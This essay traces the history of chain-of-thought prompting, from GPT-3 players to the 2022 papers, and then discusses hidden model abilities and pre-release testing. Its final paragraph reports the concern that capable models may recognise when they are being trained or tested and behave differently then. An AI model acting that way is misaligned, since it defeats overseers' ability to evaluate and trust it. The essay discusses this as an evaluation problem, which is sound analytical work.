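The equation row shows that words helped the model in a way that symbols alone did not. In one example from Wei and colleagues, Mike plays two 20-minute halves of table tennis, scoring 4 points in the first and 25% more in the second. Asked for only an equation, the model wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. This treats the 20 minutes as points, and although the expression happens to equal the right total, 9, the model miscalculated it. When it wrote sentences, the model worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and added the two halves. On problems with only one or two steps, an equation was often enough.

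### Model size and failures

Wei and colleagues found a threshold of around 100 billion parameters, which applied to the harder problems. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often scored lower than when they answered directly. The largest models could already do well on four easier sets of problems, and the reasoning added little there.

In the later version of the paper, Wei and colleagues added more models, including Google's PaLM. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly above the 55% scored by a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on the problems and combined with a verifier.

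To see what the extra size fixed, they also read 45 wrong solutions from a PaLM with 62 billion parameters. Of these, 20 misunderstood the problem and 18 left out a step. In one problem, four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team of five players, with a coach for each team. The smaller PaLM counted 40 players but only four coaches. The largest PaLM counted 12 people per school, including the coaches, and got the correct total of 48. The largest PaLM also fixed many of the other mistakes.

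Wei and colleagues checked whether the 137-billion-parameter model reached correct answers through correct reasoning. They read 50 of its GSM8K solutions that ended in the correct answer, and the reasoning was sound in all but two. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were right apart from a small error, such as a slip in arithmetic or one missing step. The rest had serious errors.

They also reported how much the results depended on who wrote the prompt. One test was a version of the parity problem that GPT-3 users had struggled with in 2020. A coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Their examples showed how to count the flips and check whether the number was odd or even. The model got 99.6% right with one researcher's written reasoning and 71.4% with another's. Without any reasoning it got 50%, the same as guessing.

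The gap was even wider when the researchers asked a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried hard but could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without that prompt, the paper might have listed the task as something the model couldn't do.

The gains on common-sense questions were less consistent. PaLM correctly judged whether sentences about sports were plausible 95.4% of the time, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. But PaLM barely improved on CommonsenseQA, and GPT-3 did not improve on that test or on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

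### "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues' prompts still needed worked examples. Four months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that one sentence could replace the examples.

Their method uses two prompts. The first gives the question and starts the answer with "Let's think step by step", so the model has to continue from there. The second repeats the first prompt and the model's reasoning, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The second prompt serves the same purpose as the words that Reynolds and McDonell inserted, but it doesn't require monitoring probabilities.

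Kojima and colleagues mostly used text-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They tested it on 12 sets of questions, including these:

| Test | Without the sentence (% correct) | With the sentence (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Working out dates | 49.3 | 67.5 |
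| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| SingleEq (easier word problems) | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub (easier word problems) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The sentence helped most on problems that needed several steps. It made little difference on easier problems, and the score on CommonsenseQA fell. When the model had difficulty choosing, its reasoning often ended with several answers to a question that allowed only one.

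Some of the gains on other tests came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, the score rose from 12.7% without the sentence to 54.8% with it. But guessing yes or no should get about half the questions right, so many of the answers behind the 12.7% were probably in the wrong form. When the researchers asked for the answer with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it.

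They had the same problem with four coin flips. The model scored 12.8% without the sentence, and the plain wording raised this to 53.8%, but here adding the sentence still made a large difference, raising the score to 87.8%. In 2020 Gwern had suggested that a written procedure might get GPT-3 to solve parity. With this newer model, a sentence that mentioned no procedure was enough for a short case of the problem.

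Worked examples still did better than the sentence when they suited the task. Eight of them raised the model's score to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, while eight examples with only answers gave 33.8% and 15.6%. When Kojima and colleagues used worked examples from CommonsenseQA for the MultiArith problems, the model scored 27.0%, much lower than with the sentence and no examples.

### How the earlier phrase scored

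Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different sentences on MultiArith, including the one from Reynolds and McDonell. These ten show the range:

| Start of the answer | % correct |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
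| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

The phrase from 2021 came fourth. The model scored 17.7% without any opening sentence, and the older phrase improved on that by about nine-tenths as much as "Let's think step by step" did. The two phrases were 39 problems apart on MultiArith's 600 problems. That is more than chance would usually produce, but "Let's think step by step" was the best of 16 phrases on this set of problems, and its lead might well be smaller on another.

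The word "First," did almost as well as the best prompt, while sentences about restaurants and the weather did not help. This suggests that the exact wording matters less than whether it makes written steps the natural continuation, as a fictional teacher did in AI Dungeon.

The 72.2% score came from text-davinci-002, which had much more training than the original GPT-3 that Reynolds and McDonell used, so their phrase might not have scored as high in February 2021. But Kojima and colleagues also found large gains from their own sentence in the original GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell would probably have found a clear improvement if they had tested their phrase on a few hundred problems.

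### What the 2022 papers cite

In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues wrote that "our work is the first to use a prompting-based approach" to bring out reasoning in large, ready-made models. They cited Reynolds and McDonell, but only for the observation that small changes to a prompt can affect the results. They did not mention the advice to reason before giving a verdict or the posts that Reynolds and McDonell had credited.

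Taken literally, the claim to be first was wrong. Reynolds and McDonell had published prompts that made GPT-3 write out its reasoning, though they did not show that this raised accuracy. Brockman had measured an improvement on Word in Context in 2020, and EleutherAI had probably measured one on arithmetic a few months before Wei and colleagues' paper.

Google's own researchers had also shown the effect earlier, in a narrower area. Two months before Wei and colleagues' paper, Nye and colleagues reported that a few worked examples helped a 137-billion-parameter model with polynomials and short programs. Maarten Bosma was an author of both papers. Wei and colleagues discussed the earlier paper and fairly described their work as extending it from programs to ordinary language. They could reasonably have claimed to be the first to show the effect across many kinds of reasoning.

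The later version leaves the sentence out of its main text. There, Wei and colleagues credit the researchers behind the 2017 algebra rationales with pioneering written steps for word problems. They still cite Reynolds and McDonell only on how much prompts vary, and they cite none of the hobbyists' posts.

Kojima and colleagues gave Reynolds and McDonell more credit. They described the splitting phrase as similar to their own work, included it in their comparison and named its source. They added that Reynolds and McDonell had treated it as specific to one task and had not measured how well it worked.

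Kojima and colleagues were right that Reynolds and McDonell had not measured the phrase's effect across a range of tasks, but wrong that they had treated it as specific to one task. Reynolds and McDonell called it "generic", applied it to an algebra problem and a vocabulary question, and argued that many tasks did not need a prompt of their own. Kojima and colleagues may have been thinking of another passage, which warns that general prompts are often much less effective than specific ones. But the 2021 paper already contained the idea of using one phrase for many tasks, and Kojima and colleagues showed that it worked.

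Kojima and colleagues cited Reynolds and McDonell, who had cited kleptid and Robertson. None of them cited the 4chan players' threads, which Reynolds and McDonell may never have seen.

### Copied or rediscovered

Reisner and Gwern both say the gamers found the effect first. Reisner argued in The Atlantic that the AI industry copied them, while Gwern describes academic groups as rediscovering it.

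Showing that the researchers copied the hobbyists would require evidence that they knew of the hobbyists' results and used them. The best such evidence is that Wei and colleagues cited a paper that describes the practice and names kleptid and Robertson. Presumably someone on the team had at least looked at it. But researchers often cite a paper for a single point, and this one was widely known for its argument about few-shot prompts.

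Wei and colleagues could also have reached the idea from earlier research. They describe their method as a combination of two existing lines of work, training models to write out their reasoning and giving models examples in a prompt. A team that knew both could easily think of putting the reasoning into the examples, and Bosma had already worked on a paper that did this with a scratchpad. Without a message or an interview showing that the posts influenced them, rediscovery is the more likely explanation.

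Rediscovery also fits the rest of the record better. kleptid, blixt, Brockman, Cantino and EleutherAI all arrived at some form of step-by-step prompting within about eighteen months. Some had read about each other's work, but they probably didn't all get the idea from one 4chan thread. Anyone who spent enough time watching GPT-3 fail at arithmetic could come across the idea fairly easily.

Lara Translate puts the gamers "among the first people in the world" to see what is now called chain of thought. The evidence supports this much better than the claim that they invented it. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* is the main reason anyone can still find the 4chan screenshots, but even it lists the 2017 algebra paper below them, along with an analysis of many studies in which human learners had to explain things to themselves.

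Even if Wei and colleagues did not copy anyone, they can be criticised for not acknowledging the most relevant passage on prompting GPT-3 to reason, which was in a paper they cited for something else. A sentence about it would have led readers to kleptid and Robertson without detracting from Wei and colleagues' own results.

### Noticing, establishing and spreading the effect

Different people deserve credit for noticing the effect, showing that it was real, and getting others to use it. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as a single discovery.

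In July 2020, kleptid and the players on 4chan noticed the effect, and nobody has found an earlier case in GPT-3. They deserve more credit than someone who saw a lucky answer, because they had seen Dragon fail at simple sums and found a way of asking that worked. Researchers already knew that writing out steps could help models they had trained to do so. The players discovered that it could also help GPT-3 with arithmetic, without such training.

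Reynolds and McDonell then explained why it should matter whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer, and proposed phrases that anyone could reuse. Latitude published a similar explanation around the same time. Their work made the idea easier to test, but neither publication reported a test that could have shown it was wrong.

Establishing the effect took longer, and hobbyists did some of that work. Brockman counted correct answers on a whole set of test items, and EleutherAI compared scores with and without steps and added a control for the length of the text. Each tested one kind of task on one model, although EleutherAI tried several sorts of arithmetic. Their results therefore did not establish that written steps would help with anything else.

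Wei and colleagues answered that doubt for many other tasks. They tested several families of models, and their math results held up when they took the prompt examples from GSM8K, whose solutions were written by paid workers. They also reported where reasoning did not help, which the screenshots could not show.

The finding about model size was the one hobbyists were least able to produce. Most of them had access to one or two models and little reason to pay for hundreds of runs on the weaker one. By comparing five sizes, Wei and colleagues helped explain why researchers working with small models had seen mixed results.

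The researchers would have had to do all of this work even if they had cited the hobbyists. Nobody could have learned from a screenshot of Holo doing a sum, however good, whether reasoning would raise a score from 7.6% to 45.0% or only to 10%, or whether it would work with examples written by someone else.

The papers by Wei et al. and Kojima et al. also did the most to spread the technique among researchers. "Chain of thought" gave people a name to search for and cite. "Let's think step by step" was short enough to remember, and a user could add it to a question without writing any examples.

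Later surveys credit researchers with the method. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) says that Wei and colleagues proposed chain-of-thought prompting, and that Nye and colleagues had tried scratchpads before them. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says the method was "first proposed" in a research paper and does not mention GPT-3's users in that passage. This credit is accurate for the named method and its standard format of question, reasoning and answer, but it could mislead readers into thinking that nobody had made GPT-3 reason in steps before 2022.

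But Reisner's headline that the gamers "accidentally invented AI 'reasoning'" gives them too much credit. AI companies now train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the people who developed that training have a separate claim to credit. The players did not train any models, and neither did Wei and colleagues or Kojima and colleagues, who used only prompts.

Researchers also still disagree about whether "reasoning" is the right word. Wei and colleagues left open whether their models were really reasoning. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine reported on research in which removing half of a model's written reasoning hardly lowered its performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warned that such text "may not be linked to the final output". The 2022 results still stand, since a model can benefit from writing out its reasoning without needing every line. But the accuracy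 gains are much better established than any account of what the written steps do inside today's models.

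## What the delay shows about hidden abilities

The papers that measured how much written steps helped GPT-3 came a year and a half after its release. Some writers see this delay as a warning that if a model's own developers can miss such a large effect, their pre-release tests may understate what users will later get the model to do.

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic wrote that there is "no known evaluation or analysis procedure that can rule out surprises" like GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. Andy Matuschak goes further in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a short note last updated in January 2024. He counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and suggests that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release.

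Overlooking a model's ability to solve word problems does little harm, but overlooking other abilities could do a great deal. Bowman mentions that GPT-4 at first appeared able to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and that OpenAI had to work hard to remove this ability. OpenAI could try to remove the ability only because it had found it.

### How well the argument holds

The argument has three premises: GPT-3 already had the ability when OpenAI released it, OpenAI's tests missed it, and testers could make the same mistake again.

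The 19-month delay is the least convincing part, because it is measured from one paper to another. kleptid posted on 17 July 2020, seven weeks after the GPT-3 paper and five weeks after OpenAI opened its service. Bowman dates the discovery to "several months" after GPT-3's broad deployment and cites mainly research papers, although he also cites Gwern's collection of unpublished reports in a footnote.

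The shorter delay still supports the basic warning, since players found the effect after release and OpenAI's published tests had not shown it. But it weakens Matuschak's conclusion. People with a game subscription and no special tools needed only weeks, so OpenAI could quite possibly have found the effect by trying a wider range of prompts. This suggests that OpenAI's testing was too narrow, but it doesn't show that no testing could have worked.

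Someone at OpenAI may also have noticed the effect and not published it. There is no evidence of this, and the researchers seem unlikely to have left out a method that raised some of their weakest scores.

A single case also can't show how often tests miss a model's abilities. GPT-3 became the standard example because the effect was so large, and people rarely write about models in which users searched for hidden abilities and found none. Bowman claims only that testers can't rule out such surprises, and one example is enough to support that. It would take many more examples to show that tests usually understate models' abilities by a wide margin.

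### How much the original GPT-3 gained

The most quoted figures come from a later model. According to OpenAI's September 2022 guide for developers, "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's score on a set of math problems from 18% to 79%, but the model tested was the instruction-trained text-davinci-002. The later version of the chain-of-thought paper by Wei and colleagues also uses text-davinci-002 for its main GPT-3 results, so neither set of figures shows what testers could have found in the 2020 model.

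Kojima and colleagues also tested the original model, along with an earlier instruction-trained version called text-davinci-001. These are their scores on MultiArith:

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 (% correct) | text-davinci-001 (% correct) | text-davinci-002 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
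| Eight examples with working | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

The sentence helped the original GPT-3, but the model still got four out of five problems wrong. Examples with working helped much more. OpenAI's 2020 tests also put solved problems in the prompt, so the fairest comparison with them is between examples with and without working. Adding the working raised the score on the 600 problems from 8.1% to 44.3%.

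The original GPT-3 therefore had a large hidden ability, though a less impressive one than the 79% suggests. The effect appeared only in the full-sized model; the next largest version, with 6.7 billion parameters, rose from 4.0% to 6.3%.

After instruction training, text-davinci-001 did much better than the original model with the sentence but somewhat worse with worked examples, so the two models' best scores were close, at 47.8% and 44.3%. This suggests that the early training mostly made the ability easier to bring out with a plain request. This effect can't explain the 93.0% that text-davinci-002 reached with worked examples, so that model seems to have become better at the problems themselves.

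OpenAI has not published full details of the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this improvement came from worked solutions. Kojima and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought the published descriptions showed no special preparation for multi-step reasoning.

### What the prompt supplied

"Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic and nothing about the problem at hand, so any correct working that follows has to come from the model rather than the prompt. When Kojima and colleagues read 50 correct answers that text-davinci-002 had produced with this sentence, they found correct reasoning in 94% of them.

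The model text-davinci-002 scored 84.8% with two worked examples, about 90% with four and 93.0% with eight. Two short examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, so they probably did more to show it what a solution should look like and where it should end than to teach it a method.

In one of the problems, Adam buys 13 fair tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the Ferris wheel, and the question is how much he spent on the ride. With only the sentence, the model worked out that all the tickets cost 117 dollars and that the nine he used cost 81, which is the answer. It then subtracted 81 from 117 and answered 36. With worked examples, it stopped at 81. The model could do the necessary calculation either way, but the examples kept it from continuing past the answer.

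Some prompts supply much more than this, as Robertson's did. Before a model's release, testers can reasonably count a result as something the model can do if other users could reuse the prompt on new problems without knowing the answers. This includes results obtained with the eight worked examples, but not those that depended on Robertson's live corrections.

OpenAI's guide similarly describes the belief that GPT-3's capabilities are "fixed across all contexts" as a common mistake. A tester who follows this advice would report that the original GPT-3 solved 44% of these problems in one attempt with eight worked examples, without claiming that this was the most it could do.

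### Reinforcement learning and base models

AI companies mostly use reinforcement learning to train models that write out long reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. A model trained this way is often called a reasoning model.

This training is another way to look for hidden abilities. If it mainly brings out what a base model can already do, GPT-3 was probably not unusual in having hidden abilities. But if it mostly creates new abilities, even the best prompts can't be expected to reveal them in a base model.

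In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. Their mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They let each model try every problem many times and counted the problem as solved if at least one answer was correct. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

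The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

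Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct solutions more frequent but added no fundamentally new reasoning. The base models could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models solved. The trained model's solutions were also probable outputs of the base model, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

A model that gets hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics set. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program has to pass a series of tests and guessing hardly ever works.

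The result's meaning depends on how one counts rare successes. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128, so under pass@k the problem may count as solved, just as it would for a model that succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who asks only once is far more likely to get a correct answer from the second model.

The single-attempt scores may also make the base models look worse than they were. Yue and colleagues gave them no solved examples, to keep the comparison even, and note that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text without them. Part of the gain from training may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected form, much as worked examples helped GPT-3.

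### Better sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning without training, by changing how they sampled text from a base model. The usual method picks one token at a time, while theirs favours whole solutions to which the model gives a high probability.

A program that always takes the likeliest next token can miss the likeliest complete solution. Suppose a model would write one solution that begins with "First" 40% of the time, and three different solutions that begin with "So" 20% of the time each. The program will choose "So", which has a 60% chance of being the first word, even though the likeliest complete solution begins with "First". Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions favors "First", because its one solution gets 0.16, while the three "So" solutions get 0.04 each, or 0.12 in total.

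Karan and Du used the fourth power instead of the square. No program can list every possible solution, so theirs writes a stretch of text, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It keeps or discards the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. It repeats this many times without access to the correct answer.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The tests are 500 competition problems from MATH, 164 programming problems from HumanEval and 198 science questions from GPQA.

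| Method | MATH (% correct) | HumanEval (% correct) | GPQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Their method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, and beat it on programming by only six problems. It used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

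Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, accounts for about 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH, so much of the improvement required no new method. Anyone who tested this model only with ordinary sampling would have badly underestimated it.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less impressive for another model, Phi-3.5-mini. Karan and Du's method raised its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 73.2%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 13.4%. That version was trained only on mathematics and became worse at programming, so it is a poor standard to beat. But the rise from 21.3% is still good evidence that the model could do much more than it did at first.

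### Inside a reasoning model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for traces of reasoning in a base model's internal activity. They studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution, often with the word "Wait", and tries something else. For their reasoning model, they used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

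Researchers gave a base model text that a reasoning model had written and recorded the base model's internal activity shortly before each point where backtracking began. They then subtracted its average activity elsewhere, which left a pattern associated with backtracking. Adding this pattern to the reasoning model's activity made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activity did not cause backtracking.

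The base model therefore contained a pattern that the reasoning model used, but the base model did not use it in the same way. Ward and colleagues suggest that training had repurposed an existing signal. This falls short of showing a hidden ability, because there was no sign that the base model could backtrack if given the right trigger. The researchers also caution that they studied one model and found only part of the mechanism. The pattern and backtracking each sometimes occurred without the other.

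### Evidence that training adds abilities

The best evidence on the other side comes from Yue and colleagues, who also tested a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a method called distillation. The distilled model did better than its base model at every number of attempts, even the largest, so this training seems to have added abilities that repeated sampling did not find in the base model. Ward and colleagues' reasoning model was also distilled, which may be why their result looks like a mixture of old parts and new behaviour.

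Yue and colleagues also left open whether larger-scale reinforcement learning would go beyond the base model. Their results cover the methods and fairly small models available in early 2025, so they don't set a limit on what later training can add. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side, claiming in its title that this kind of training can extend reasoning beyond the base model.

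*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) found broader internal changes than Ward and colleagues did. It compared base and reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, treating each written solution as a series of shifts between internal states. The reasoning models had more distinct patterns of movement between states, and transferring these patterns to base models improved their performance on hard problems. This suggests that training changes how a model organises a whole solution. A base model might still occasionally produce a well-organised solution, so the finding doesn't contradict the results from repeated sampling.

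Base models often have more reasoning ability than their ordinary scores show, and some kinds of training add more. None of these experiments used GPT-3, though. The newer base models were probably trained on many more worked solutions than GPT-3 was, because people had been publishing step-by-step answers from AI models for several years. The experiments are therefore better evidence about hidden abilities in general than about what GPT-3 could do in 2020.

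### What testers can do before and after release

Testers can allow for hidden abilities by adding a safety margin to their results, by training the model further to see how much it improves, and by testing it again after release. GPT-3's history and the later experiments show some strengths and weaknesses of each method.

Choosing the size of a safety margin is difficult. To cover the effect of worked examples on MultiArith, OpenAI would have had to assume that users could get more than five times the score it had measured with answer-only examples. That margin would have been far too large for easier problems, where written steps made little difference.

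Repeated sampling can give an estimate of a model's hidden ability on a particular task. Yue and colleagues compared the share of problems a base model solved at least once in 256 attempts with the share its trained versions solved in a single attempt. The base model's share was more than 40 percentage points higher for all six training methods they tried, so as an estimate of what those methods could achieve, it would have erred on the high side. But this approach works only when answers are easy to check, and other kinds of training, such as distillation, can take a model beyond what its base model manages.

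Further training, or fine-tuning, can reveal abilities that prompting does not. OpenAI's guide describes a method by Eric Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues in which a model writes explanations for its answers, then trains on the explanations that led to correct ones. On a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 73% with this method, compared with 37% with step-by-step prompting and 60% with ordinary fine-tuning. Testing with prompts alone would have shown only about half the accuracy the model could reach with modest training.

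However, the training examples have to let the model use the ability. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give answers without working, it did far worse than when it wrote out its solutions. If OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by fine-tuning it on answers without working, it could easily have missed the effect again. A good result after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. That matters less when the concern is misuse, if users could do the same training themselves.

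Testing again after release would have worked well for GPT-3, since the first reports appeared within weeks. Someone would have had to read AI Dungeon threads and Twitter, or try new prompts regularly. The main drawback is that users may find a dangerous ability first. OpenAI could restrict GPT-3 because it ran on the company's own computers, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Bowman warns that some risks may be impossible to reduce adequately if people discover them only after release.

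Bowman considers good positive results much more reliable than negative ones, but he also thinks some failures reveal real weaknesses rather than hidden abilities. His example is negation, which language models of the time still handled badly after researchers made honest efforts to improve them.

### Late discoveries since GPT-3

The particular gap hobbyists found in 2020 has mostly closed. Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, and tests of these models usually allow answers long enough to include the steps. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while Hendrycks and colleagues had limited GPT-3 to 20 tokens on their competition problems.

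Tests still set limits that can hide an ability, just as requiring an immediate answer did. A model may do better with more tokens, more attempts or access to other software. Bowman expected in 2023 that companies would increasingly use language models as agents that carry out long tasks, which gives testers many more setups to try.

Other discoveries have also come late, though the documented ones are narrower. Karan and Du published their sampling method in October 2025, using Qwen2.5 models released the year before. In 2026, Brauer and colleagues reported that meaningless filler text nearly doubled the score of DeepSeek V3, another 2024 model, on small systems of equations. That case is fairly close to GPT-3's, because users only had to change the prompt.

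The "inner monologue (AI)" directory lists other papers that might describe comparable cases. The title of one 2025 paper, by Leviathan and colleagues, reports that repeating the prompt improves models that don't write out reasoning. Another, by Huang and Yang, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as capable of winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The titles alone don't show how large the gains were or whether the developers already knew about them.

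Newer models also raise a problem that GPT-3 did not. Bowman notes that more capable models are better at recognising when they are being trained, and may learn to behave as expected then and differently at other times. If a model also does this during tests, trying more prompts may not reveal what it can do, because it could recognise those prompts as tests too.
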